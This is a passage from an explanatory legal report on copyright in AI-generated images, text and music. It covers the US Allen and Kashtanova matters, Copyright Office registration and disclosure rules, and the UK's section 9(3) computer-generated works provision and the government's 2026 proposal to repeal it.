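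Allen relies mainly on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the photograph case that Judge Howell relied on in *Thaler*. The company accused of infringement argued that the photograph, a picture of Oscar Wilde, was the product of a machine. The Supreme Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and found that the photographer met that definition because of the choices he made.

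Allen concludes that a court should look for the creative choices a person made and not deny protection because of the technology. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), a lawyers' article on the case, quotes his argument that courts have never refused photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over specific results. Lee, the professor supporting him, wrote that the refusal violated the Copyright Act and that it disregarded copyright law's long practice of accommodating new technologies and new ways to create.

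Allen also complains that the Office invented its test. The Office considers whether a human or a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase from a 1965 remark by the head of the Office. The Office answers that this only restates *Sarony* in accessible terms. The dispute over the phrase may not matter much, because if the judge discarded it and used the Supreme Court's definition, he would still have to decide who originated the singers, the stage and the light in Midjourney's image.

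The comparison with a camera is weakest on this question. Sarony, the photographer, built a scene in his studio for the camera to record, whereas Allen described a scene and the model built it. Allen's lawyer cites an article by Christine Haight Farley to argue that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera, which would make Sarony's role more like Allen's. The government's lawyers call this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it. They are right about what the case decided, but the history makes the contrast between arranging a scene and giving instructions look less sharp.

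People get copyright in casual snapshots, which involve far less thought than 624 prompts, but that copyright is narrow. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that copyright protects a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting. His court hears appeals from Colorado, so the judge in Allen's case must follow that ruling. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), another appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father and daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes, what they carried or the church behind them.

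If the Colorado court treated Midjourney as a kind of camera, Allen might get a copyright in whatever he could trace to his own decisions. This would be more than the Office has offered him for Midjourney's image, but less than the copyright in the whole picture he has insisted on.

### Chance and adoption

Painters and photographers rely on chance too. Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint landed, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in a forest does not decide when an animal walks past. Allen argues that "luck-based creation has a long history of protectability" and that the Office is treating AI users more harshly than other artists.

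The Office replies that it is concerned with control, not predictability. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and where each addition went, and made the marks with his own movements. The wildlife photographer chose the location, angle, speed and exposure. In both cases, chance operated within limits the artist set. In Midjourney's images, the starting noise and the model account for nearly all of the expression, so two runs of the same prompt can differ in subject, composition, light and colour.

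This distinction is sensible, but it is one of degree. Viewers of a wildlife photograph may care most about the animal's pose, which the photographer did not choose. A Midjourney user also sets limits on the image, through the prompt and the software's settings. The Office thinks those limits are too loose, but it has not said how tight they would need to be. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that neither the Office nor the courts have drawn a bright line.

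Allen also argues that an artist can adopt an accident as their own. The argument comes from *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might change the copy, and that the engraver could adopt the change and copyright it. On this theory, Allen became the author of Midjourney's image when he chose it.

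The remark was not necessary to the decision, and it concerned a slip of the engraver's own hand. The law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo have argued that if adopting a work could substitute for taking any part in making it, copyright would in effect give adopters rights in ideas. Gervais makes an analogy to a gallery visitor, who does not become the author of a painting of an elephant at sunset by looking for one and finding it. Even Allen concedes in his motion that picking a shell off a beach may not make someone its owner.

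Adoption is probably the weakest of Allen's arguments, because the expression was already in the image when Allen chose it, even if choosing one image from about 2,500 takes taste and patience. Choosing several images and arranging them in a book is different, because the person creates a new arrangement.

### A prompted image in Beijing

A Chinese court has accepted much of what Allen is arguing. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), an infringement case about an image made with Stable Diffusion, the Beijing Internet Court required a human author, as American law does, and held that the user was the author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court relied on his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments, which it thought showed his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. Allen used about four times as many prompts. The court and the Office differ mainly in that the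 court treated choosing and adjusting prompts as creative work that the image reflects, while the Office treats it as giving instructions that somebody or something else carries out. The ruling is not a binding precedent even in China, and it has no force in the United States, but it shows that requiring a human author does not by itself rule out copyright in a prompted image.

### Models that edit on request

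Allen's case concerns software from 2022. In footnote 7 of their brief, the government's lawyers write that the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, which can edit an image step by step in plain English. They had a procedural reason to leave these models out, since the judge is reviewing the Office's 2023 decision about an older version of Midjourney. They also had a tactical reason, since much of their argument depends on Allen having had to accept or reject each image whole, which users of the newer models don't have to do.

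Suppose the student with the picture book asks for a girl and a fox beside a river, then tells the model to move the fox to the far bank, replace the oak with a willow and make the light colder. The model changes nothing else. Each instruction alters a picture that already contains the student's earlier decisions, so the process is much closer to painting than to generating a new picture at random.

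The Office had already partly accepted this in its January 2025 report, which discussed a Midjourney tool that lets users select one region of an image and regenerate it with a new prompt. In the company's demonstration, a user turns part of a meadow trail into a stream. The Office wrote that, "unlike prompts alone", such tools can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is original enough for copyright depends on the case. The general conclusion about prompts is therefore narrower than it sounds, and people who have mostly used image models since 2025 may never have worked in the way it describes.

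Even with editing tools, the user is still comparable to a client commissioning an artist, since clients also ask for changes. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a producer made suggestions to an animator and wanted details of an animated clip changed, but the court held that this did not make the producer its creator. When the student asks for a willow, the model still determines how the willow looks. The student's best claim would be to the arrangement of the scene (what is in it and where each thing goes), not to the bark, the fur or the girl's face.

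The Office predicted, however, that systems which optimise prompts automatically might leave users with less control and strengthen its conclusion. OpenAI now has a model that fits this prediction, since it can reason its way from one line of text to a finished illustration. Whether a user of a particular service has a plausible claim to authorship may therefore depend on how they used it.

The Office would find no author if the student typed one short prompt for each of the eleven untouched pictures and accepted the results, and most commenters on its study would agree. The student would have a better argument for authorship than Allen has if they built the pictures up through dozens of specific edits, but they would need to keep the prompts and intermediate images and be willing to show them to the Office.

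## Which parts of an AI-assisted work can be registered in the United States?

The U.S. Copyright Office registers works that contain AI-generated material if a person also contributed enough creative expression, but the registration covers only what that person contributed. In its 2025 report, the Office accepts three kinds of contribution. People can feed their own work, such as a drawing, into a model and keep copyright in whatever part of it is still visible in the output. They can creatively change an output. Or they can choose several outputs and arrange them creatively, alone or with other material.

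AI-generated parts do not prevent copyright in the rest of a work. A film with AI special effects or backgrounds is still copyrightable as a film, even if nobody owns copyright in the effects or backgrounds alone. Separating the person's contribution from the model's is difficult, but a few registrations show how the Copyright Office does it.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The artist Kris Kashtanova first registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page graphic novel, on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova wrote the text and used Midjourney to make the pictures. The application did not mention AI, so the Copyright Office assumed a person had created the whole book.

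The Office then saw press accounts of how Kashtanova had made the pictures. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* reports that on 28 October 2022 the Office said it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that the book was a work of human authorship. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was merely a tool, which would have made Kashtanova the author of every picture. Alternatively, the lawyer argued, the book was a compilation, a work whose creativity lies in how someone selected and arranged its contents.

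In February 2023, the Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second. It found that Kashtanova had made creative choices in selecting the images and in arranging the images and words on each page. It cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, the new registration covers the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI artwork. It does not cover any individual picture.

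*Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* describes how Kashtanova also edited some of the pictures in Photoshop, for example by changing the shape of characters' mouths. Gizmodo quotes the Office as calling these changes "too minor and imperceptible to supply the necessary creativity for copyright protection". The Office objected to how little Kashtanova had changed, so larger edits could still qualify. Jason Allen's edits might have qualified if he had agreed to disclaim the rest of his image.

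### *Rose Enigma*

Kashtanova next tried to register a single picture, *Rose Enigma*. According to *Artist Seeks Copyright Of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing* (Hu, 2023), the artist made it by giving the image model Stable Diffusion their own hand-drawn picture and a prompt for a young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head, in a photorealistic style with cinematic lighting.

Kashtanova used a model to turn a line drawing of a masked face into something like a photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office could still see the drawing in it, including the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the shapes of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed "any non-human expression", such as the lighting, the shadows and the three-dimensional look of the lips and rosebuds. The Office registered the picture with a note limiting the claim to the "unaltered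 human pictorial authorship" clearly visible in the deposit (the copy sent in by the applicant) and separate from the model's work.

This may be the most useful of the three routes in practice, because it is hard to copy the whole output without copying the drawing inside it. But the protection depends on how much of the person's work remains visible in the output. The Office refused to register *SURYAST*, an image a model had made from the applicant's photograph, partly because the output did not clearly show what was creative in the photograph.

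### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* without any human drawing. The image shows a face of coloured glass with a third eye and a slice of half-melted cheese on its head. Keirsey generated a first image from a prompt, then revised it by inpainting, which regenerates one selected region at a time. He chose the regions, generated several versions of each and picked the ones he wanted. He made roughly 35 of these edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025).

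The Office refused the application in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke replied with an explanation and a timelapse video of Keirsey's process, and the Office registered the image on 30 January 2025 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"*, 2025). Invoke is the legal author because Keirsey made the image as its employee. Invoke (2025) says it claimed rights in how he selected, coordinated and arranged the inpainted pieces, but not in the pieces themselves.

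The registration was a decision on one application, and courts are free to disagree with it, though Invoke called it a "landmark ruling". *Rose Enigma*, also made with an image model, had been registered earlier, but this was the first registered image in which a model had generated every part. Invoke sells the software, so it had a commercial interest in the result. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) describes the registration as "as much a legal development as it is advertisement".

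In *Cheese and AI*, the copyright lawyer Patry (2025) suggested that one might see little difference between Keirsey's first and final images, and added that the changes had taken only ten minutes. If Allen's 624 prompts do not help his claim, the short editing time shouldn't weaken Keirsey's. The similarity matters more because nobody owns the first image, so the less Keirsey changed, the less his company's copyright covers.

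ChatGPT Is Eating the World objects that the Office wrongly distinguishes prompting from inpainting, since inpainting also uses prompts. It argues that the Office should ask only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. The objection is fair, because a user who writes "put a slice of cheese on her head" and gets exactly that has decided where the cheese goes as clearly as one who marks the top of the head and asks for cheese. The Office's best answer is that marking a region also limits what the model may change, which an ordinary prompt does not reliably do.

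The number of edits probably helped. The U.S. Copyright Office says it generally will not register a compilation of only two or three elements, because choosing so few takes too little creativity. Keirsey made 35 edits. Someone who replaced only one tree and one cloud would have trouble making the same claim, although they might still have a claim to any part they painted by hand.

### A book of AI-written text

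The Office has applied the same approach to prose. Elisa Shupe self-published *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel based on her life, under the pen name Ellen Rae. The Office rejected her application within about a week but registered the book in April 2024 after she appealed, according to a Wired article excerpted in *AI Machinations* (2024).

Authors normally register the whole text of a novel. In a passage that Currier reproduces, Wired reports that the Copyright Office instead recognised Shupe as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". Her registered copyright therefore covers how the text was selected and arranged, but not the sentences that the model wrote.

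### What a rival may still copy

Copyright in an arrangement is narrow. *Copyright Developments in the Law* gives the example of an anthology of existing short stories, whose editor can own copyright in the order of the stories without owning any of the stories. Unlike those stories, AI-generated items may have no owner, in which case a rival can copy them without anyone's permission.

Copyright would not stop a rival from printing one of the Midjourney pictures from *Zarya of the Dawn* on a poster, or from using several of them to illustrate a different story. The rival could not reproduce Kashtanova's pages, because that would copy the text and the arrangement. A rival could also reuse a model-written paragraph from Shupe's novel but could not reprint the book. The registration doesn't determine how much a rival would have to reorder the paragraphs to avoid infringement, and the Office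 leaves such questions to the courts.

Copyright law has long protected the arrangement of a compilation even when its parts are not protected. This rule can seem strange when applied to a single image, mainly because most people would not think of the parts of an image as separate items. A reader commenting on ChatGPT Is Eating the World thought it absurd that the placement of Keirsey's cheese counts as human artistry while the cheese itself does not, though it would if he had painted it.

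### What applicants have to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (March 2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial. This extends an older duty to identify material that applicants could not claim, such as earlier published versions or drawings that belonged to somebody else.

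In a webinar that June, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), officials explained how to apply the test. Applicants should imagine that a person had made the AI's contribution. If that contribution would be creative enough for copyright, they must disclaim it. The officials worked through some invented examples:

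| Work | What the AI did | Must the applicant disclaim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Young adult novel | Suggested names, plot points and dialogue, none of which the author put in the book | No |
| Textbook | Checked spelling and grammar, numbered the pages and generated a table of contents | No |
| Television episode | Blurred faces and licence plates | No |
| Picture of a car and a deer in a forest | Sharpened the image, or changed the background from green to blue | No |
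| The same picture | Generated the forest | Yes |
| Children's book in rhyming couplets | Supplied two lines of verse on six or seven occasions | Yes |
| Film remake | Recreated the New York skyline and produced some special effects | Yes |

As the example of the rhyming couplets shows, even a small AI contribution can meet the low threshold for originality and trigger the duty to disclose. The low threshold usually helps authors, but here it disadvantages them. When an audience member asked for an exact limit, the officials said they could not give a number of words, pixels or notes.

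### Filling in the form

An applicant with AI-generated material to disclaim goes through these steps:

1. Choose the Standard Application. The Office's other forms have no field for excluding AI-generated material.
2. Name the human author. Applicants should not list the model, or the company that provides it, as an author just because they used it.
3. Describe the person's contribution under "Author Created". This might be "text", or the selection, coordination and arrangement of human-written text and AI-generated pictures.
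4. Describe the AI's contribution under "Material Excluded", on the screen headed "Limitation of Claim". A phrase such as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" is enough.
5. List what the registration should cover under "New Material Included". The system gives an error message if the applicant completes only one of these last two fields.
6. Send in a complete copy of the work, including the parts that the claim excludes.

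Applicants do not have to list every use of AI on the form. For a book that mixes human and AI-generated drawings, the U.S. Copyright Office would usually accept "some AI generated artwork" in one field and "some human created artwork" in the other. Applicants who are unsure what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and an examiner will contact them.

These short descriptions make the form easier to complete, but they leave the public record vague. A reader who sees that a certificate excludes "some AI generated artwork" can tell that part of the book may be free to copy, but not which part. The officials described the disclaimer as a flag for courts and the public, who can investigate if a dispute arises.

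Some authors can avoid disclosure by registering their own work before they use AI on it. If someone writes a book in Spanish and has a model translate it into English, Copyright Office officials advise registering the Spanish text. The Office would probably refuse to register the translation, but anyone who copies it also copies the Spanish book's expression, so the author can sue on the Spanish registration. An illustrator can likewise register a drawing before having a model alter it, even if only the altered version will be published.

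### What happens if the applicant says nothing

An applicant who notices the omission while the application is pending can contact the Office, which will add a note for the examiner. After registration, the applicant can correct the record with a supplementary registration, which does not erase the original entry. Each entry keeps its own date, and a court can decide which date applies.

If an application left out essential information, the U.S. Copyright Office may cancel the registration, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn*. If the work mixes human and AI material, the Office may instead add a note that limits the claim. In 2023, officials said they were not generally reopening registrations made before the guidance came out.

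The omission can also matter in a lawsuit. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court interpreted the first condition to require that the applicant was "actually aware of, or willfully blind to" the inaccuracy, so an honest mistake about the facts or the law does not invalidate a registration.

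Not knowing about the disclosure rule can excuse an omission, so a novelist who had never heard of the rule is better protected than a publisher whose lawyers have read it. The Copyright Office thinks courts are unlikely to find that an applicant knowingly omitted information before 16 March 2023, when it announced the rule. The excuse becomes less convincing as the rule becomes better known.

The second condition gives applicants another possible defence. Someone who wrote a book but didn't disclose that a model drew the pictures could argue that the Office would have registered the text anyway. The Office would probably reply that it would have refused the claim as submitted, as it did with Allen's. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Jon Havrilesko v. Petry Home Builders LLC* (2026) takes a similar position in a dispute over building plans. A court had asked whether the Office would have refused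 registration if it had known that the drawings incorporated another author's work, and the Office answered that it would have. That case did not involve AI, and a judge could treat undisclosed AI-generated pictures differently.

Losing a registration does not destroy the copyright in the human-made parts, but the owner can lose the advantages that registration brings in a lawsuit. Hiding AI-generated material does not give an applicant the right to sue over it, even if the registration certificate survives a challenge under section 411(b), according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

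### How many works the Office has registered

By June 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works it knew contained generative AI material. By January 2025, it had registered "hundreds". The law firm Reed Smith put the number of registrations with AI disclaimers at over a thousand by May 2025. In January 2026, the Office told the court in Allen's case that it had granted "thousands" of registrations for works created using AI.

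These figures show that disclosing AI use does not usually prevent registration, but they are a poor guide to how many registered works contain AI-generated material. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and mostly relies on what applicants tell it. A work "created using AI" also need not contain anything that its author had to disclaim. The totals count registrations with any human contribution, so they include books whose authors wrote all the text and used AI only for the pictures.

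### Registering the picture book

The student with the picture book can make three claims. The claim to the text is the simplest because the student wrote all of it. In the officials' closest example, a children's book with human text and AI pictures, the applicant claimed only the text.

The student can also claim the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, as Kashtanova did. The Office would want to see creative choices, such as using only some of the model's pictures, placing one across two pages or setting a sentence inside another. Adding pictures to a story may not be enough. The congressional report on the 1976 Act gives "a work published with illustrations" as an example of bringing together too few elements to make a collective work, which is one kind of compilation. Twelve pictures the student carefully placed throughout the text support a stronger claim than one picture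 on each page in the order of the plot.

The third claim is to the repainted picture. If the student gave the fox a new face and painted a different sky, those changes are much more substantial than Kashtanova's edits to a few mouths, and the student can probably register them. The claim would not cover the trees that the model generated and the student left unchanged. It would be in doubt if the student made the changes with an AI feature in Photoshop, because the Office applies the same test to AI-generated edits.

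On the registration form, the student would claim the text, some artwork and the arrangement, and would exclude "some artwork generated by artificial intelligence". A rival could then reprint the eleven pictures the student did not alter with a different story, and could use the model's original version of the twelfth if they found a copy. If the student had instead sketched all twelve scenes and asked the model to finish them, as Kashtanova did with *Rose Enigma*, the rival could not copy whatever remained of the sketches in any of the pictures.

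## Who is the author of a computer-generated work in the United Kingdom?

Under section 9(3) of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The government thinks the user who prompts a general-purpose AI model is usually the author of its output. No British court is known to have applied the rule to generative AI. In March 2026, the government proposed removing the rule unless evidence emerges that it is still useful.

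### The rule in the 1988 Act

Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". An earlier draft used the phrase "a computer". Hansard's *HL Deb 02 November 1988 vol 501 c316* (1988) records that the trade secretary, Lord Young, had the "a" removed because it should not matter whether people used one computer or several. The change is useful now that image services run on many machines at once.

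Section 9(3) covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, including software and still pictures. It treats a person, not the computer, as the author. That person can be a company and is normally also the first owner of the copyright. Under section 12(7), the copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer generated the work. The author has no moral rights to be named or to object to distortions of the work. Someone who writes a story without a computer's help can have these rights, and copyright that lasts for their life plus 70 years.

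The section applies only if nobody is the author in the ordinary way, so a court would first ask whether the user is the author. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "write me a short story about a fairy". Someone who types this is like a person who suggests a plot to a novelist, and is not the author of the result. A very specific prompt might be closer to dictating a letter, where the person dictating is the author even though a secretary writes it down.

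British courts may be more receptive to this argument than the U.S. Copyright Office. In *Cala Homes v Alfred McAlpine Homes*, a 1995 case about house plans, the High Court held that a man who had given draughtsmen detailed instructions was a joint author of the plans they drew. A short prompt is still unlikely to be enough. A&O Shearman describes a Prague case about a DALL·E picture of hands signing a contract, made from a prompt of two or three sentences. The court found that the claimant had not proved authorship and that the picture did not result from a person's creative activity.

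### Why Parliament adopted it

British courts had already dealt with computer output without a special rule. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), a newspaper had used a computer to produce grids of five-letter sequences for a prize competition, and a rival had reprinted them. Mr Justice Whitford held that the programmer was the author of the grids, comparing the computer to a pen and calling it "no more than a tool".

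Whitford had also chaired a committee that considered the question in 1977. The committee and a 1981 government paper discussed three possible authors: the person who wrote the program, the person who supplied the data and the person who ran the computer. In 1986, the government decided against a special rule. It said that if nobody had used any skill or effort, "then no work warranting copyright protection has been created".

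The following year, it introduced a bill that contained one. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an article based on archival research, reports that lobbyists feared the Copyright Act 1956 protected computer output only if a person had directly controlled its conception and execution. They wanted a right like the one for sound recordings and films, which protects investment and does not depend on creativity.

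Under the 1988 Act as first enacted, the author of a recording or film was whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary" for making it. Section 9(3) uses almost the same words for computer-generated works. But it applies them to stories, tunes and pictures, which have to be original, and Parliament did not explain how a work without a human author could be original.

Lord Young told the House of Lords that this was the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and that it would let people invest in such systems "with confidence". The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that ministers also had in mind statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems (early AI programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning). Such material was expensive to produce in the 1980s and did not clearly qualify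 for copyright.

### A video game about pool

A&O Shearman knew of only one decision that had expressly applied section 9(3). In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), the High Court judge David Kitchin considered Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game. Its designer, Mr Jones, had drawn images in Photoshop and written a program that combined them into a complete picture, or frame, for each moment of play. When a player turned a knob, the program selected an image of the cue at the right angle and placed it over the table.

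Kitchin held that the frames were artistic works. He did not need to decide whether Jones or the program had created them, because Jones was the author either way. If they were computer-generated, Jones had made the necessary arrangements by writing the program and devising the game's appearance and the rules that produced each frame. The player's choices affected what appeared on the screen, but Kitchin held that the player was not an author, because the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the necessary arrangements.

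Some commentators conclude that the author of AI output will normally be the programmer. *Nova* doesn't support such a broad rule. Jones had planned every ball and cue that could appear, whereas the developer of an image model hasn't planned a user's picture of a fox. The user who asks for the fox also contributes more to the picture than a player does to a game's images by turning a knob.

No party in *Nova* argued that the player owned any copyright. The dispute was between makers of rival games, and the defendants did not contest that the frames were artistic works. Nova lost because the defendants had not copied a substantial part of its game, so the ruling on authorship did not affect the result.

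Nova is a better guide to products that leave users little to decide. Suppose an app has a fixed cast of animals, a single drawing style and a button that produces the next illustration. The company has designed most of what can appear, and a child who presses the button is much like the player in Nova.

Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, reads the judgment as equating "arrangements" with artistic skill. This seems doubtful, because Kitchin gave the player's lack of artistic skill and lack of arrangements as separate reasons. Parliament had also heard during the bill's passage that the person who makes the arrangements will not have made "any personal, creative effort".

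### The user, the developer and the operator

Courts have interpreted similar words in cases about recordings and films. A&O Shearman explains that the courts look for the "moving force", the person who instigated the work and organised what was needed to make it. Someone who only presses the button or only provides the money does not qualify.

With a commercial image model, there are usually three candidates:

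- The user instigates each picture, decides what it is for and chooses whether to keep it. But someone who types one line and accepts the result has organised very little.
- The developer did the expensive work of building and training the model. It usually finished that work before the user thought of the picture, and had no part in deciding that anyone should make it.
- The operator runs the service, and may be the developer or another company that licenses the model. It supplies the computers and may rewrite prompts or block some results, but it generally does so for all its users and not for one picture in particular.

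The user probably has the best claim, if only because the developer and operator are so remote from any particular picture. The UK Government takes this view, although it gives no reasons and its opinion does not bind a court. The claim would be stronger if the user planned a series of pictures, supplied reference images and rejected dozens of attempts. OpenAI, which is both developer and operator, told the government that it does not claim copyright in outputs. A company's contract with its users can change who ends up with the rights, but not who the author is under section 9(3).

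Some users do much of a developer's work themselves. The French collective Obvious made *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018, by feeding 30,000 portraits to a publicly available algorithm written by Robbie Barrat. If section 9(3) had applied, Obvious would have had a better claim to authorship than Barrat, because it had the idea for the project, supplied the data and prepared the result for sale. Barrat's code was essential, but he had not organised the making of the portrait.

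People whose work developers used to train a model have a much weaker claim to authorship. The model may depend on their pictures, but they did not arrange for it to make a new one. If an employee prompts a model as part of their job, the employer will normally be the first owner, and might be the author if it organised the project.

### Can a work without an author be original?

Having an author under section 9(3) does not mean that a work is protected by copyright. Section 1 of the Act protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works only if they are original, and section 9(3) contains no express exception.

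In 1988, a work was original if its author had put enough skill, labour or judgement into it. In *Infopaq* (2009), the European Court of Justice adopted a different test, under which a work is original if it is its "author's own intellectual creation". In later cases, European judges have looked for free and creative choices that give the work the author's "personal touch". In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), a case about charts in trading software, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the European test applies in British law.

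The threshold is not high. In *Infopaq*, the court accepted that even 11 words from a newspaper article might qualify. Lord Justice Arnold explained in *THJ* that a work with little creativity gets narrow protection, so only a close copy infringes. But the test still seems to require some creativity from a person.

Goold argues that this makes section 9(3) contradictory. A computer-generated work must be original to have copyright, and only a human author can make it original, but by definition it has no human author. Anyone who supplied the originality is an ordinary author, with longer copyright and moral rights, and does not need section 9(3). If nobody did, there is no copyright for the section to allocate. According to Goold, the contradiction has existed since 1988, because skill and judgement are also human qualities. A&O Shearman thinks *Infopaq* made it worse.

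Lawyers have suggested several ways to make the section work. Andres Guadamuz treats it as an exception to the originality requirement. This reading would give the section a purpose, but Parliament put it among the rules on who the author is rather than the rules on which works have copyright.

Lionel Bently suggests that a computer-generated work could be original if it is new or if the computer did not copy it. Goold compares this to Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he chose. The Act already has a "not copied" test for recordings and films, so it would be odd for Parliament to have used "original" to mean the same thing for pictures.

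The textbook *Copinger* would count the skill and labour of the person who made the arrangements. The government's 1986 paper would similarly have made the author whoever provided the essential skill and labour. But the skill of organising a project may not show in the finished picture, and if it does, the organiser may well be an ordinary author.

Another textbook, *Laddie, Prescott and Vitoria*, suggests asking whether the work would have been original if a person had made it. A&O Shearman prefers this approach, which would protect a detailed picture of a fox but not a plain line drawing of a triangle. The U.S. Copyright Office uses a similar test to decide which AI-generated material applicants must disclaim, so the approach is at least workable. The wording of section 9(3) supports it no more than the other suggestions, but it keeps the ordinary standard of originality and requires a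 court to imagine only that a human made the work.

Goold's argument is hard to answer on the text alone. But courts are reluctant to conclude that Parliament passed a section that can never apply, and the UK Government thinks they are unlikely to reach that conclusion about section 9(3). A judge who wanted to give the section some effect would probably use something like the imaginary human author.

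*Time to repeal section 9(3)* makes the more practical criticism that the section is needed less and less, because courts have been willing to find ordinary human authors for highly automated output, as Whitford did in *Express Newspapers*. Generative AI could mean the section is needed more often, because a user may contribute only an idea and the developer only functional code, in which case neither is an ordinary author.

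### Recordings, films and broadcasts

Copyright may protect AI-generated music and video even if section 9(3) has no effect or Parliament removes it. British law protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts without an originality test. A recording or film must not be a copy of an earlier one, but it does not have to be creative. The UK Government says that a recording of birdsong has much the same protection as a recording of music, and that AI-generated recordings and films also qualify.

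Under section 9(2) of the Act, a recording's author is its producer, and a film's authors are its producer and principal director. Section 178 defines a producer as the person who makes the necessary arrangements, so it can be just as hard to decide whether the user, developer or operator of a music service is the producer.

This protection is also narrower than copyright in a song or a screenplay. If a user generates a song, copyright in the recording can stop a rival from selling copies of the audio file, but not from hiring a singer to perform the same words and tune. To prevent that, the user would need copyright in the words or the tune, either as the ordinary author or under section 9(3).

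Film copyright has a similar limit. The High Court held in *Norowzian v Arks (No. 1)* that a person infringes it only by copying the footage itself. Nova had to concede at trial that the rival games did not infringe its film copyright, because their makers had not copied Pocket Money by photographic means. A rival could probably generate a new video of the same scene without infringing the first video's film copyright.

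AI-generated text and still pictures do not have this second kind of protection, apart from a publisher's short copyright in the typographical layout of a published edition. They would therefore lose the most if Parliament removed section 9(3).

### The government's proposal to remove the rule

In June 2022, the government decided not to change section 9(3) because people rarely used it and there was little evidence that it did harm. The government consulted again from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 on whether to keep the protection for computer-generated works as it was, clarify it, or remove it. It preferred to remove the protection unless the responses showed that it had positive effects.

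The consultation, which was mostly about training AI models on copyright works, received 11,520 responses. Fewer than half addressed computer-generated works. According to the UK Government's report, which it published on 18 March 2026, the answers included:

| Question | Online responses |
|---|---|
| Should the current protection stay? | 78% of those who answered were not in favour |
| Would the legislation benefit from legal clarity? | 87% of those who answered said yes |
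| How would removal affect your organisation? | 34% answered, and 41% of them expected a negative effect |

These figures do not measure public opinion, because many of the responses came from the creative industries and many repeated or adapted template letters. People who opposed the protection often feared that AI-generated works would flood the market and compete with human ones. Few AI companies discussed the protection in detail, and some, including OpenAI, said that removing it would not affect them.

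Although 41 per cent expected a negative effect, this does not necessarily contradict the government's finding that hardly anyone uses the protection. Most respondents skipped the question, and the most common written comment from those who answered was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some of the figures offered were speculative, and the government suspected that one estimate of lost licensing income might refer to AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright.

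Some respondents wanted creators to receive a share of the rights or income if a model was trained on their work. Others proposed a separate right lasting two to ten years, like the one for recordings. *Submission* (2025), an academic's response to the consultation, argued that Parliament should amend section 9(3) to cover generative AI directly, because such systems are more than tools but not fully creative.

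The government concluded that there was "minimal evidence" that anyone actively used the protection or that it had a material effect on creativity and innovation. It also noted that the United States and China attract more investment in AI without an equivalent rule. It proposed to keep monitoring how people use section 9(3) and to remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value".

This puts the burden on supporters of section 9(3) to produce evidence, which is difficult because Britain has no copyright register. A company could rely on section 9(3) in a licence or a warning letter without leaving any public record, so the lack of court cases does not prove that nobody uses it. But the consultation gave companies a chance to describe such uses, and few seem to have done so.

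Section 9(3) appears to have remained in force in early December 2026. Removing it would take legislation, and the proposal to do so gave no date. In June 2026, the official text of section 9 listed no outstanding amendments. The government's August reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* concerned the disclosure of training data.

### The picture book before and after repeal

Suppose the student makes the picture book in Britain in 2026, and also uses a music model to produce a song to go with it. The student's rights would probably be as follows:

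| Part of the project | Under current law | If Parliament removed section 9(3) |
|---|---|---|
| The handwritten story | Ordinary copyright for the student's life plus seventy years | No change |
| The eleven untouched pictures, from short prompts | Probably the student's until the end of 2076, if a court accepts that they can be original | No copyright |
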